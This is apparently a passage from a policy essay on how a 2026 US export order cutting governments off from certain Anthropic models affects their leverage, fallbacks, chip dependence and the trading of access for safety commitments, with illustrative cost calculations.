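Preparing a substitute takes more than signing a second contract. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models, including indirectly through other suppliers' products. It also advised them to check whether their own rules, promises to customers and testing procedures allowed a substitute. An agency that first does this work after a cut-off has to add it to T.

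The fallback must also be one that the same state cannot cut off. Many users could switch from Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only because the order named two models rather than every American one. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models after talks with American officials, so a second American supplier may come under the same pressure as the first.

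A fallback also does not protect a government from the panopticon effect. An agency that keeps sending its questions to an American company remains exposed to American demands for the data, even if it could leave quickly. Anthropic, for instance, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. The Swiss army staff worried mainly about this kind of exposure. Only an exit, or a system that the supplier cannot see into, would remove it.

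### Whether using leverage destroys it

Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that cutting customers off drives them away. After Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary, foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expects the June order to do similar damage, and notes that 46 countries are already putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

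Suppose ten governments each face a threat worth €240 million, and the supplier's home state carries out its threat against one of them. If the other nine then prepare fallbacks, the threat against each falls to €60 million. The home state therefore loses €180 million of leverage over each of the nine, or €1,620 million in total.

This assumes that frightened governments actually drop foreign platforms. The Snowden case suggests that many do not, since Microsoft and Amazon still lead the European cloud market more than a decade later. The scandal changed European law more than European buying habits. Kerry's count of sovereign AI projects also includes many that governments must have started before the order, so it can't be used to measure how many projects the order prompted.

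Still, a cut-off stops software from working, which surveillance did not do, so customers who have lost a service once have a stronger reason to prepare for the next time. The decisions about Palantir do little to show whether customers respond this way, because Germany's armed forces refused the company before the order, France may already have planned to leave, and Poland signed its contract five months after the order.

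American companies would also suffer from lost trust. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). This gives Washington a reason to use the power rarely, and perhaps the companies a reason to lobby against its use.

### Whether leverage lasts while no equal model exists

Governments reacted to the order by talking about sovereignty, but Britain and the EU also asked for their access back. A threat to cut off access still works if its targets want the product that much. Finnish MEP Aura Salla said Europe was "better off without these models" because of the cybersecurity risks they pose. Christakis replies that giving them up would weaken European hospitals, banks and power companies, which need the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

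How much a government loses therefore depends on what it uses the model for. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged that the order would do little economic harm in the short term, because other models could do most of the same work and European administrations had not yet built much on American ones. For most users, T was close to zero. But cyber defenders had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, and their losses could come all at once if an attacker found a flaw the model would have caught.

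Even at the frontier, competitors limit how long losing access to one model matters. Nextgov reports that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of models from the big American developers. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

Suppose open-weight models match a given American model after six months, and an agency needs another three to approve one. Withholding the American model then delays the agency by nine months. If each month of delay costs the agency €10 million, the total is €90 million. But American companies will have released something better by then, and the agency cannot use that either. The United States can therefore renew its leverage with each release, for as long as its companies stay ahead.

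Exits from Palantir hardly affect leverage over access, because that leverage comes from frontier models. Government spending on European model developers could reduce it, but only if their models became good enough to substitute for American ones.

### Whether leverage moves to chips and computing power

A third view is that exits will shift the contest for leverage to hardware. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps the specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers a country needs to run advanced AI. In their model, a rival can hold a country back by attacking its supply of any of these through diplomacy, economic pressure or force. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it identifies possible pressure points but cannot rank them.

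The United States had already tried to set worldwide conditions on access to chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, mostly in western Europe and Asia, could buy advanced chips with few limits. Countries in the middle tier faced caps, though companies there could get more chips if they met American security standards. Much of eastern Europe, including Poland, was in this tier, so the rule divided the EU. The bottom tier included China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

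The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was repealing the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Washington still requires licences to export chips to some destinations. But the repeal showed that the terms of access can change with an election, which makes them a poor basis for long-term plans.

Chips a government has already bought keep working, so an embargo hurts it only when it needs more or better ones. But a replacement industry would take many years to build. If losses begin after d months, the threat is worth c × (T − d). The table again uses invented figures and a loss of €10 million a month.

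| What the home state withholds | Months before losses begin | Months to replace | Most the threat is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | 0 | 6 | €60 million |
| Updates and licence for a platform on the agency's own servers | 6 | 24 | €180 million |
| New AI chips | 24 | 120 | €960 million |

The chip embargo is the most damaging threat in the table and also the slowest to take effect. A government would have two years to negotiate, find other suppliers or wait for a change of policy in Washington, so the threat gives little leverage in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

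Other countries have leverage at this layer too. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. American developers are also short of computing power. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from its competitor xAI. If Europe built data centres that American companies needed, Washington would have to consider the damage to those companies before it cut Europe off.

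This kind of mutual dependence complicates the case for leaving. Customers that buy a lot from American companies have some protection against a cut-off, because the companies would lose that revenue. If half of Europe's buyers leave, the companies would lose less from a cut-off, and the remaining buyers would have less protection. Government contracts are probably too small a part of the companies' revenue for this to matter much, but it could matter if private firms followed their governments in leaving.

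### Access in return for safety commitments

Leverage over access could also help make AI safer. A state whose companies have the most capable models could offer them to other governments on conditions such as protecting the models from theft, reporting misuse and sharing safety test results. Governments that wanted the models would have a reason to accept rules they might otherwise reject. The Diffusion Rule worked partly this way, since it offered more chips to companies that secured their data centres.

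The June order led to a similar bargain, but with a company. To get its models back on sale, Anthropic promised American officials early access to new models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government testing, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. A government that can stop sales can evidently obtain such promises from a developer, though Anthropic says it favours this kind of regulation. Nobody has yet obtained similar promises from a foreign government by stopping sales.

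Exits and fallbacks would limit how demanding the safety conditions on access can be, but would not rule conditions out. For example, a government with no alternative would accept safety rules that cost it €100 million if losing the service would cost it €240 million. A government that could switch to a fallback within six months would refuse the same rules if it could lose at most €60 million. Both would accept cheap rules, such as a requirement to report misuse.

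A move to open-weight models would limit leverage over access more, because nobody could withdraw an agency's copy if the agency ignored the rules. Nobody could withdraw copies from users whom everyone would like to stop, either.

Leverage may also be a poor way to obtain commitments. A government will accept burdensome rules only if it believes that obeying them will preserve its access. The June order gave allies no such assurance, and the Commerce Department can still reimpose the controls. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would make the conditions more credible and give customers less reason to leave.

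Cutting off allies can damage safety work directly. Chatham House argues that restrictions on foreign safety institutes weaken the evidence and cooperation countries would need in a shared crisis. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. It could include joint testing, but Chatham House warns that it would also make other countries more afraid of falling behind.

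Buyers can set conditions as well. AI Frontiers proposes that middle powers such as France, Britain, Japan and India agree on common testing methods and purchasing standards for models. A developer that wanted their business would have to meet those standards. This works best for governments that could leave but have not, since a developer has little reason to listen to one that has already left or cannot leave.

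Britain's experience shows that customers can't take access for granted. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, yet Britain lost access with everyone else. In September, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, although OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.
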